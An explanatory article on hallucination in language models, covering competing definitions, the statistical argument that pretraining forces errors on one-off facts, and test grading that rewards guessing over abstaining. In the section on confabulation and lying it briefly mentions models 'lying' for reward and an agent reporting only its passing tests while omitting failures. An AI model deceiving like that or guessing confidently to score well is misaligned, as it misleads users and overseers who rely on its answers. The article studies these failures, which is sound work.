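# Hallucination in Large Language Models: What Counts as Fabrication and How It Is Detected

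## What counts as a hallucination

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is content that a model presents as fact although nothing in its source, its input or the world supports it. Examples include an invented court case, a wrong birthday, a sentence in a summary with no counterpart in the article, and a click on a web page button that does not exist. Researchers mostly agree about such cases but disagree about the definition. Some count only false content, while others include any unsupported content, even if it happens to be true. The choice affects how often models appear to hallucinate. It also affects how well *detectors* appear to work, which are procedures that score how likely an answer is to be hallucinated.

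### An absent dog

Given a photograph of a woman throwing a frisbee in an otherwise empty park, a captioning model might output "A woman throws a frisbee to a dog." The sentence is fluent and would suit many photographs of parks, but this one has no dog. Real errors of this kind are common enough that Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) named them object hallucination in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. In one of their examples, a model described a woman with a cell phone sitting on a bench, but the picture had no bench.

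The dog comes from the way such models write. A language model breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its output one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. Developers train it on this task, called *next-token prediction*, using very large amounts of text. Current captioning models work the same way, with an image as additional input. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes them as functions that take images and text and return text.

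Suppose that after "A woman throws a frisbee to a" the probabilities are 0.5 for "dog", 0.2 for "man" and 0.1 for "child", with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens. *Sampling* means drawing the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities. About half of all runs would produce "dog", and another run on the same photograph might produce "child", even if the photograph shows neither. No step checks whether the photograph contains a dog. The image shifts the probabilities, but word patterns learned in training can outweigh it. Rohrbach and colleagues illustrate this with a plate of broccoli that a model captioned as having "a fork" beside it. A second model, which predicted objects from the image alone, proposed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. A third, which used only the preceding words, ranked "fork" first.

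The model turns its input into probabilities through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token, called the token's *hidden state* at that layer. Self-attention, the core mechanism of these models, adds weighted information from other tokens to each token's vector, so the vector for "dog" depends on the woman, the frisbee and the image as well as on the word. People who build detectors are interested in hidden states because these may contain information that the finished sentence does not show.

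Judging the caption requires splitting it into *atomic claims*, statements small enough to be true, false or unknown on their own. This caption contains about five: there is a woman, there is a frisbee, the woman is throwing the frisbee, there is a dog, and she is throwing to the dog. The first three are true and the last two are false. A method that grades whole captions will fail this one, while a method that grades claims will give it three out of five.

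One text *entails* another if the truth of the first makes the second true. The caption entails "there is a dog", but "there is a dog" does not entail the caption. Two texts contradict each other if the truth of one rules out the other, and they are neutral if it leaves the other open. Suppose the *reference*, meaning whatever one judges the claim against, is a written list of what the photograph contains: woman, frisbee, grass, trees. If the list is complete, it contradicts the claim that there is a dog. If the annotator listed only the main things, the list is neutral about the dog, and a careful judge has to answer "unknown". Much of the disagreement over the word "hallucination" comes from this difference between claims that the reference contradicts and claims that it leaves open.

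Researchers commonly compare detectors by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores above a random sound one, with ties counting half. Suppose a detector scores five captions, and a higher score means more suspicion. Two captions mention an absent object and score 0.9 and 0.4. The other three are sound and score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Matching each hallucinated caption with each sound one gives six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three sound scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value does not show at which score to reject an answer.

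The AUROC also depends on how annotators label the captions. Suppose the caption that scored 0.6 adds that the woman is playing "on a Sunday", which the photograph neither confirms nor rules out. An annotator who counts all unsupported content will move this caption to the hallucinated group. With three hallucinated captions (0.9, 0.6, 0.4) and two sound ones (0.3, 0.1), all six pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC rises to 1.0 even though the detector and its scores haven't changed.

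### From broken translations to false beliefs

In computer vision, "hallucination" first had a favourable sense. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace this sense to work on sharpening low-resolution images and filling in missing regions, which aimed to add plausible detail. Vision researchers later used the word for objects that a captioning or detection system reported but the image did not contain. Ji and colleagues justify borrowing the term from psychology on the grounds that hallucinated text reads as if it had a real context behind it, much as a human hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real.

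For text, the use of "hallucination" to mean an error comes from machine translation. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, credit this sense to a 2019 paper by Katherine Lee and colleagues, who made small changes to an input sentence and got translations that no longer had anything to do with it. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) separates hallucinations under perturbation, where a misspelling or a change of capitals is enough to ruin the translation, from natural hallucinations, which occur with unaltered input and are rare. Yan and Meng (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, describe hallucinations as fluent sentences that are barely related to the source. In this tradition, a hallucination is output that has lost its connection to the source altogether, so an ordinary mistranslation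 does not count.

The threshold for hallucination is lower in other tasks. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words, however short, that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and inferences from the document are allowed. They classify hallucinated spans by where the material came from. Their running example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system produced the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This hallucination is *intrinsic* because the system combined Khan and the office of mayor, which both appear in the article, into something the article does not support. Another system renamed the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an *extrinsic* hallucination because no Nigel appears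 in the article.

Ji and colleagues kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them differently. In their version, which has become the standard one, intrinsic content contradicts the source, and extrinsic content can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. If the source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the source doesn't mention China, the addition is extrinsic. The two definitions can classify the same phrase differently. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is intrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definition but, on a strict reading, extrinsic under Ji and colleagues', because the Goldsmith article doesn't rule out that Khan had been mayor at some earlier time. Rates of intrinsic hallucination from different papers can therefore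 be compared only after checking which definition the annotators used.

Older definitions of hallucination depend on a source text, which translation and summarization provide but a question to a chatbot about who won a Nobel Prize does not. Ji and colleagues define hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and Liu and colleagues describe how researchers broadened "source" to include knowledge bases and eventually whatever is known about the world. *Faithfulness* is consistency with the source, while *factuality* is agreement with the facts of the world, so a faithful summary of a mistaken article is unfactual. More recent surveys tend to count both kinds of failure as hallucination. For instance, Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define it as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external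 evidence.

The latest extension of the term covers agents, which are models that browse web pages, run programs or edit files over many steps. An agent hallucinates when its output or actions don't match the state of its environment, for example when it tries to open a file it has no evidence of or click a control that is not on the page.

### World, view and policy

Liu and colleagues (December 2025, revised June 2026) argue that all of these definitions are a single definition with different settings. They say every use of the word assumes a world that determines what is true, the model's view of that world, and a policy for cases where sources conflict. Most papers leave at least one of these three unstated.

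The *reference world model* W consists of a set S of possible states of the world, a set H of possible interaction histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and a set R of rules about which states and histories can go together. W can be a document, a database, a game simulator or a running program, and it is separate from the AI model. The *view function* V selects the part of W relevant to an input x, and in the paper's examples it records what the AI model can observe. The *conflict policy* P determines which source prevails when sources disagree, such as a retrieved document over what the AI model learned in training.

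The next step is to extract C(y), the set of atomic claims that a user can see in the output y. Given x, W and P, a truth function T then labels each claim c true, false or unknown. The output y contains a hallucination if and only if T labels at least one claim in C(y) false. For the caption, W is the content of the photograph, V is the whole photograph, and P gives the photograph priority over what parks usually contain. T labels "There is a dog" false, so the caption contains a hallucination.

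Their opening puzzle shows what the policy does. A user gives a model the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. Liu and colleagues expect a summarization researcher to call this a hallucination, because the answer contradicts the source. They expect a researcher on open-domain question answering to accept it, since Holmes indeed has no address. They pose the puzzle without working it through, but their machinery gives a verdict for either policy:

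| Claim | The passage is the only authority | Real-world facts override the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character | unknown | true |
| Holmes has no real address | false | true |
| Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street | true | false |

Under the first policy, the model's answer contains a hallucination because its second claim is false. Under the other policy, the answer is sound, and the reply "221B Baker Street" would be the hallucination. Neither researcher is wrong about Holmes. An annotator might also decide that a passage about where Holmes lives leaves open whether the address is real, mark the claim as unknown, and find no hallucination even under the first policy. The result therefore depends partly on how claims are extracted and read, not only on the definition of hallucination. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat claim extraction as a design decision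 for whoever builds the test.

The boundary of the value "unknown" is also unclear. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, which, according to a retrieved document, is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model outputs that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million inhabitants. Liu and colleagues mark the capital and its location as false and the population as unknown. One could object that a country with no real capital has no real population either, which would make the population claim false too. Two readers can therefore draw the line between false and unknown differently within one short answer, which is awkward because the whole definition depends on that line.

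In the agent example, the user tells the agent to find and click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The page has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent issues a click on a button with the identifier "submit-btn" and says it will now click Submit to complete the payment. W is the structure of the page, with the rule that the page's code lists every interactive element. V is that code, which the agent receives in full. P gives the page priority over the user's instruction. Without this rule, the agent would have some basis for its claim, because the instruction mentions a Submit button. Under P, the agent has hallucinated because its claims that the button exists and is available are both false.

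An agent can fail on the same form without hallucinating. Suppose it identifies both buttons correctly and notes that the card number is missing, but clicks "Confirm Payment" anyway. Liu and colleagues would call this a planning error, because the agent's beliefs are correct but its action is wrong. If the agent reads the page correctly but goes off to compare prices on another site, it has ignored the goal, which is an instruction-following error. Better access to the page could keep an agent from inventing a button, but it wouldn't fix either of these errors.

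Liu and colleagues also want to exclude incentive errors, in which the model may in some sense register its uncertainty but training has pushed it towards confident answers. But their formal definition applies only to the claims in the output, so it counts a false claim as a hallucination whatever produced it. Excluding incentive errors would require evidence about the model's internal state, which the definition does not call for.

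Others define hallucination much more broadly. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on models that detect and correct hallucinations, lists eleven types. They include output of the wrong task type (such as a summary when the user wanted a translation), violations of a required length or format, and the omission of details from a text that the task required the model to render completely. Alansari and Luqman likewise count a full paragraph when the user asked for one sentence. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, none of these is a hallucination unless the text also contains a false claim. Their narrower definition seems better for studying detection, because checking the length of an answer requires no evidence about the world and doesn't measure how well a method finds fabrications. But it excludes omissions, even though a medical summary that leaves out an allergy can be as dangerous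 as one that invents a diagnosis.

The scheme works best where a computer can store the entire reference world. In chess, a program can check a claim such as "White can capture Black's queen in one move" against the position and the rules, without human labels. For open questions about the real world, Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded and dated reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. They accept that this measures consistency with the snapshot rather than truth.

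### False, or only unsupported

For Liu and colleagues a claim has to be false, and "unknown" is not enough. For Maynez and colleagues lack of support is enough. The Goldsmith article contains a case that separates the two. It does not give the year of the mayoral election, and one system's summary placed the election in 2016, which was correct. Maynez and colleagues class the year as a hallucination, of the kind they call factual. With the article as the sole reference, the truth function of Liu and colleagues returns "unknown" for the year, and with the wider world as reference it returns "true". In neither case is the year a hallucination. (The same summary also gave the Conservatives an MP by the name of Zac Goldwin, who does not exist, so as a whole it fails on any definition.)

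Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark unsupported spans in summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had a summary from each of four systems and a one-sentence summary by the BBC's journalist. All three annotators marked at least one of the same words as hallucinated in 73.1% to 79.3% of the systems' summaries and 76.9% of the journalists'. If all unsupported content counts as hallucination, the journalists hallucinated about as often as the systems, because they included things they knew that were not in the article body. But only 7.4% of the journalists' summaries contained intrinsic hallucinations, compared with 16.9% to 19.9% of the systems'.

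In a second round, annotators checked the systems' unsupported summaries against Wikipedia and web searches. More than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Maynez and colleagues did not check the journalists' sentences in this round but reasonably presumed they were factual, so the contrast between true human additions and false machine additions is partly an assumption. For systems of that generation, a lack of support was a strong sign of falsehood. The sign was already a little weaker for the system that gained most from pretraining on general text, which had the largest share of summaries that were unsupported but true, at 7.8%. Models today absorb far more background knowledge, so the sign has probably weakened further, though this study does not measure by how much.

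Maynez and colleagues consider hallucinations in a summary acceptable if they improve it and are factual given the document and background knowledge. Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature is more wary, because a reader with only the document cannot tell a true addition from an invented one. They also note that language models sometimes reproduce private details from their training data, such as a person's email address. Ji and colleagues count such an address as a hallucination even if it is accurate, because the input did not contain it. "Hallucination" is probably not the best name for a privacy breach, but the example shows that unsupported true content can do harm.

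Another problem is how to classify lucky guesses. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) defines hallucinations as instances where "a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true". OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of their number, Adam Tauman Kalai, and got three different dates, all wrong. They also consider a model that doesn't know a person's birthday and guesses "September 10", which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If the model gives that answer for 365 people, it will be right about one of them on average. Under OpenAI's definition, the other 364 answers are hallucinations and the correct one is not, although the model guessed every time. This definition suits OpenAI's purpose of showing that tests reward guessing over *abstention* (answers such as "I don't know"), but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether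 the model had any basis for the date.

"Unsupported" can mean here that the reference does not support the claim or that nothing available to the model did. In summarization the two meanings coincide because the document is the reference and the model has all of it, which may be why Maynez and colleagues did not need to separate them. The meanings differ in the birthday example, where public records support September 10 but the model had no evidence for it. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, W contains the date and V is empty. Their truth function depends only on W, so the lucky guess does not count as a hallucination. A definition under which it did would also have to use V or some fact about how the model arrived at its answer.

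In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) define *confabulations* as a subset of hallucinations in which claims are both wrong and arbitrary. Arbitrary means that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the outcome of sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues exclude false statements made in pursuit of a reward, systematic failures of reasoning, and errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a misconception. They consider it unhelpful to group these mechanisms together. A correct answer to the sotorasib question is not a confabulation, but asking the question several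 times shows that it is only one of the answers the model gives. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word in much the same sense, for answers that a model gives without sufficient knowledge and that vary from sample to sample.

Four cases show where these definitions part:

| Case | Maynez and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | OpenAI | Farquhar and colleagues (confabulation) |
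|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true year that the article lacks | yes | no | no | no |
| A lucky guess at a birthday | does not apply (no document) | no | no | no, though wrong guesses to the same question count |
| A wrong birthday that changes from run to run | does not apply | yes | yes | yes |
| A popular misconception, stated confidently in every run | does not apply | yes | yes | no |

None of these definitions is correct for every purpose. A hospital that wants summaries of patient files has good reason to require that the files support every statement, and to treat any addition as suspect until someone has checked it. For a general chatbot, the same criterion would flag most of what makes it useful. Readers can fairly expect a paper that reports a hallucination rate or a detector's score to name its reference and explain how it treats "unknown".

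### Confabulation, bullshit and lying

Many people dislike the word "hallucination". The computer scientist Mary Shaw has objected that it personifies the software and makes plain errors look like quirks. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a more exact metaphor would help researchers and the public better understand how these systems work and fail. "Confabulation", the alternative in their title, has a good deal in its favour. To hallucinate is to perceive something that is not there, and a text model perceives nothing. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* describes confabulation as the production of false memories to fill gaps in memory. The stories are coherent, and the person typically believes them and does not intend to deceive. A model's fluent, specific answer to a question it lacks the information for looks very similar from the outside.

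*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, uses "confabulations" instead of "hallucinations" because clinicians will recognize the pattern of coherent, confident and incorrect statements. Its example is a treatment plan that GPT-3.5 wrote for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the membranes around the brain. The plan looked professional but recommended starting antiretroviral therapy immediately, which a randomized trial had found raises mortality compared with waiting.

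"Confabulation" still personifies the model, however, because it is also a psychiatric term. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* itself attributes human confabulation to breakdowns of memory and self-monitoring within a conscious system. "Hallucination" also fits the dog in the photograph better, since the model has an image as input and reports something the image lacks. And the broad clinical use of "confabulation" now competes with the narrow technical one. If GPT-3.5 recommends immediate therapy on every run, the clinicians would call the recommendation a confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues would not. Liu and colleagues consider any attempt to ban or replace "hallucination" unrealistic at this point, and usage so far supports their view.

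The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater, writing in *Ethics and Information Technology*, make a more radical proposal, which is to call the output of language models "bullshit". They take the word from Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar cares about the truth and wants to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care either way. On their view, language models are indifferent to the truth of what they output, so even their true statements are true by accident. This has the merit of treating lucky and unlucky guesses alike. But if every output is bullshit, the word cannot distinguish the caption with the dog from the caption without it, as a detector must.

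There is also some evidence against complete indifference to the truth. OpenAI compares an older model, which almost never declines a factual question, with a newer one that declines about half of them. The newer model gets nearly as many questions right and far fewer wrong. If the two models have similar knowledge, the newer one must be declining mostly questions it would have answered incorrectly. This regularity in behaviour does not amount to caring about the truth, but it does mean that the model's output varies with the likelihood of error.

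Both camps can accept that fiction is not hallucination, because a story about a dog in a park, for example, does not present the dog as real. Alansari and Luqman separate hallucination from creativity, which is deliberate and serves a goal, although they admit a gray zone in which people value invented output. Whether invented text counts as hallucination depends largely on the request, since a paragraph that works well as a short story may be a bad news report.

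To lie, a speaker must believe that a statement is false and want the listener to accept it. A person who confabulates does neither, and next-token probabilities are enough to explain the dog in the caption. Farquhar and colleagues set aside cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and they understandably put the word in quotation marks. The text of a lie and the text of a hallucination can be identical, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart. For instance, the same model might give the correct answer when no reward depends on the false one, or its hidden states might encode the correct answer while it outputs another. A model can also deceive without hallucinating, as when an agent truthfully reports the three tests its program passed but leaves out the two it failed.

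## Why models fabricate, and how often they do

Language models rarely misspell words but often invent birthdays, dissertation titles and the meanings of acronyms. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech gave the most developed explanation of this difference in a September 2025 preprint. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The researchers prove that a good imitation will contain errors about facts that follow no pattern, even if the text itself contains none. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model's behaviour, which should remove many of these errors. The researchers argue that post-training falls short because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who choose models by test score choose models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes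 hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, revises the argument and adds an experiment.

### Judging a statement and producing one

The proof compares producing statements with judging whether they are valid. It starts from a finite set of plausible strings, each either valid or an error. For hallucination, an error is a plausible string containing at least one falsehood. The judging task is a quiz on which strings are valid. Half of the quiz strings come from the same source as the training text, which the researchers assume to be free of errors, and the other half are picked at random from the set of errors.

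Any language model can play this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every string. If there are E possible errors, the rule is to call a string valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and to call it an error otherwise. The researchers prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid strings ÷ number of errors) − δ

- The error rate is the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text.
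- The misclassification rate is the share of quiz strings that the threshold rule gets wrong. Tossing a coin would get half of them wrong.
- The ratio of valid strings to errors is small wherever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know".
- δ measures miscalibration. It takes all strings above the threshold and compares the total probability that the model gives them with their total probability in the source of the training text.

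The proof covers the two kinds of mistake the rule can make. If the rule calls some errors valid, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/E, so it produces them at least as often as drawing errors at random would. If the rule rejects valid strings, the model gives low probabilities to strings that together make up much of the real text. A calibrated model puts as much total probability on strings below the threshold as the real text does. Valid strings account for only a little of that probability, because each gets at most 1/E, so the rest is on errors. The factor of 2 appears because the quiz draws half its strings from each source.

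Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, so a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as an error under the rule. That is correct for the wrong dates and incorrect for the true one, and the misclassification rate is 0.5. No string is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

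Spelling is different because it follows patterns. A well-trained model gives "Greetings" a far higher probability than "Greatings", so the misclassification rate is close to zero and the bound no longer forces any errors.

The argument depends on δ being small after pretraining. Pretraining minimizes a loss that is high when the model gives low probability to text that occurs. If δ is not zero, training could lower the loss by multiplying all the above-threshold probabilities by some common factor and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has a δ near zero, provided it is flexible enough to make this adjustment. A small δ is a weak requirement, roughly like requiring a forecaster's average predicted chance of rain to match how often it rains. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions fit the theory, since GPT-4 was well calibrated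 after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

Besides missing facts, a high misclassification rate can also result from a model that is poorly suited to the task. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so the letters are not directly available to it. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and arrives at the correct answer, 1. The researchers also list as causes falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike anything in that text, and problems that no computer can solve in reasonable time, such as breaking a strong cipher. These causes call for different remedies, since step-by-step reasoning can help a model count letters but cannot recover a birthday it has never encountered.

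### Facts that occur once

The researchers derive a more concrete bound for facts without a pattern. In their model, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. The *singleton rate* is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples.

Imagine a tiny corpus with ten statements of birthdays. Five are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and one each is about two people known only from their obituaries. Two of the ten statements are one-offs, so the singleton rate is 20%. (The rate counts statements, not people. Half of the four people occur only once.)

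The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* defines the *missing mass* as the probability that a new example is absent from the training sample. It estimates this probability by the share of examples that are one-offs, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In the tiny corpus, about 20% of any further birthday statements would concern people the corpus does not mention. A model may well have memorized both obituaries, but its unavoidable errors concern the people it has never encountered. The one-offs only indicate how many such people there are.

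With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, m is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. The researchers also prove that some calibrated model would do about as well as the bound allows, with an error rate of no more than about 20.1% in this example.

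"Why Language Models Hallucinate" summarizes the result this way: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model (a model after pretraining only) should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This holds only approximately and for very large samples. With one million examples, the guaranteed rate drops below 8%. With ten thousand, the third term is about 0.9, so the bound guarantees nothing. The upper bound suggests that the true rate would still be near the 20% singleton rate, but the theorem does not prove this for small samples.

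The result extends a theorem that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, whose setting included no questions and no option to abstain. In that framework, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, a fact is any statement that the source of the documents can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, whether or not they are true. The 2025 version lets the analyst choose which outputs count as errors, so it can apply to falsehoods as well as unsupported claims. If the training data contains no errors, any false output is also unsupported by the data.

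### What the bound leaves open

Several assumptions simplify the mathematics. The training data contain no errors, each fact can be written in only one way, and users ask each question as often as it appears in the training data. A biography with one false claim also counts the same as a biography with ten. The researchers expect that dropping the first three assumptions would lead to more errors, so they regard the bound as conservative. They also assume that facts are random and independent, which seems less safe to generalize from. Birthdays fit this assumption almost perfectly, but a model can often infer a scientist's field from the journals that cite her, or a politician's party from the region he represents. For such partly predictable facts, the singleton rate may overstate the errors.

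In a December 2025 talk on the OpenAI paper, Vempala raised an apparent counterexample to the theorem, a model that always outputs "I don't know" and so never hallucinates. The bound does not rule out such a model because it is badly calibrated. Suppose that 20% of questions concern people who are absent from the training data, and that real text would state a birthday for each of them. A model that answers the other 80% correctly and abstains on these gives high probability to strings that real text never contains. Its calibration error δ is 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate in the bound.

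The theorem therefore shows that a model which imitates text well must make some errors, but not that every language model must. The researchers describe a model that would avoid errors by using a question-answer database and a calculator, and responding "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's post on the paper lists as common misconceptions that hallucinations are inevitable and that only large models can avoid them. For example, a small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. The theorem also does not predict how often a chatbot hallucinates, since post-training may change calibration a great deal.

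### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination, and Kalai and his co-authors attribute its persistence to the way models are tested. If a correct answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, guessing someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores 0. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, and the researchers suspect that "I don't know" may still score lower than a decent answer with a fabricated detail.

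Their proposal is to choose a confidence threshold t and state it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model that is correct with probability p, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The preprint mistakenly prints 2, and the *Nature* version has the correct value.) Answering with 60% confidence then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it is better to abstain. Answering with 80% confidence scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it is better to answer. Under ordinary grading, both answers would be worth giving.

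The older and newer models that OpenAI compares are o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, and the test is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns apply the proposed scoring to their results, in points per 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
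| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| A program that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. With a substantial penalty, both models score below the program that always abstains, though this comparison is a little unfair because nobody had told the models about a penalty.

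Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared each model's ordinary answers with those produced by a simple remedy. The model answers twice and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. With the questions in their usual form, the remedy reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared about an accuracy leaderboard would have had a reason to reject it. When each question stated the scoring rule, the remedy scored higher than ordinary answers for all four models at all four penalties for a wrong answer (0, 1, 3 and 9). At a penalty of 0, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the gain there may come simply from having a second attempt.

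The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, so they can adjust to the stakes to some extent. But with penalties of 3 and 9, the ordinary answers of all four models scored below zero, and answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. Stating the penalty for errors is not enough to make current models abstain as often as they should.

The evidence that grading causes hallucination is weaker than the evidence that it rewards guessing. Right-or-wrong grading favours guessing as a matter of arithmetic, and the experiment shows that an accuracy score can discourage a useful remedy. Neither shows how much of today's hallucination comes from grading. Measuring that would require two teams to train otherwise identical models, one tuning for accuracy and the other for a score that penalizes errors. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that evaluations do not directly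 cause hallucinations. The proposed effect is indirect, through developers who use scores to choose data, methods and finished models.

### When silence hides a wrong picture

Liu and colleagues object to treating hallucination mainly as a problem of calibration. They imagine an agent on a web page with a "Submit" button that is missing from the agent's internal picture of the page. A well-calibrated agent might report that it isn't sure how to complete the task. It hasn't hallucinated, because it has made no false claim, but it has still failed to submit the form.

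Abstention does not correct the underlying mistake. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini made fewer errors than o4-mini because it declined more questions, not because it answered more of them correctly. Abstention still benefits users who would otherwise have relied on a wrong answer.

The objection is a reason not to judge progress by the hallucination rate alone, but it doesn't count against the threshold rule. Under that rule a correct answer still scores higher than an abstention, so a model that corrects its understanding of the page will outscore one that only abstains. *HalluWorld* (2026), a companion benchmark to Liu and colleagues' definition, sorts failures in controlled environments into perception, memory, causality and uncertainty, of which only uncertainty is plainly a matter of calibration. It concludes that many of these failures remain unsolved for frontier models.

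Better access to information helps with some of the remaining errors. Liu and colleagues describe retrieval, in which the system fetches documents for the model to read, as changing what information the model has. It works well for isolated facts that are written down somewhere, but the model can still misread a document or fail to draw an inference from it. According to the OpenAI preprint, right-or-wrong grading also still rewards a guess when a search finds no answer.

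### Recognizing a name

Statistical arguments explain why errors occur but not what happens inside a model when it answers instead of declining. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this by applying sparse autoencoders to hidden states. These small networks break a hidden state down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. The study found that some directions indicate whether the model recognizes an entity, such as a person, as one it can recall facts about.

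To test whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by shifting its hidden states along them. Depending on the direction, the model refused questions about entities it knew, or invented attributes for unknown entities that it would otherwise have declined to describe. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the steering also worked on the chat model. The researchers take this to mean that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. Their initial analysis suggests that the directions disrupt later attention heads, which normally carry an entity's attributes to the final token, where the answer begins.

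A check of this kind can misfire when a model has learned to recognize a name but hasn't learned the fact the user asked for. A model might treat Adam Kalai as known because his name appears on many papers in its training data, even if his birthday never appears there. The steering experiments make this explanation plausible, but they involve artificial interventions and don't measure how often such misfires happen in ordinary use.

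Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, directly measured whether a model leans towards answering or abstaining. Before a model writes its first token, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". If this margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

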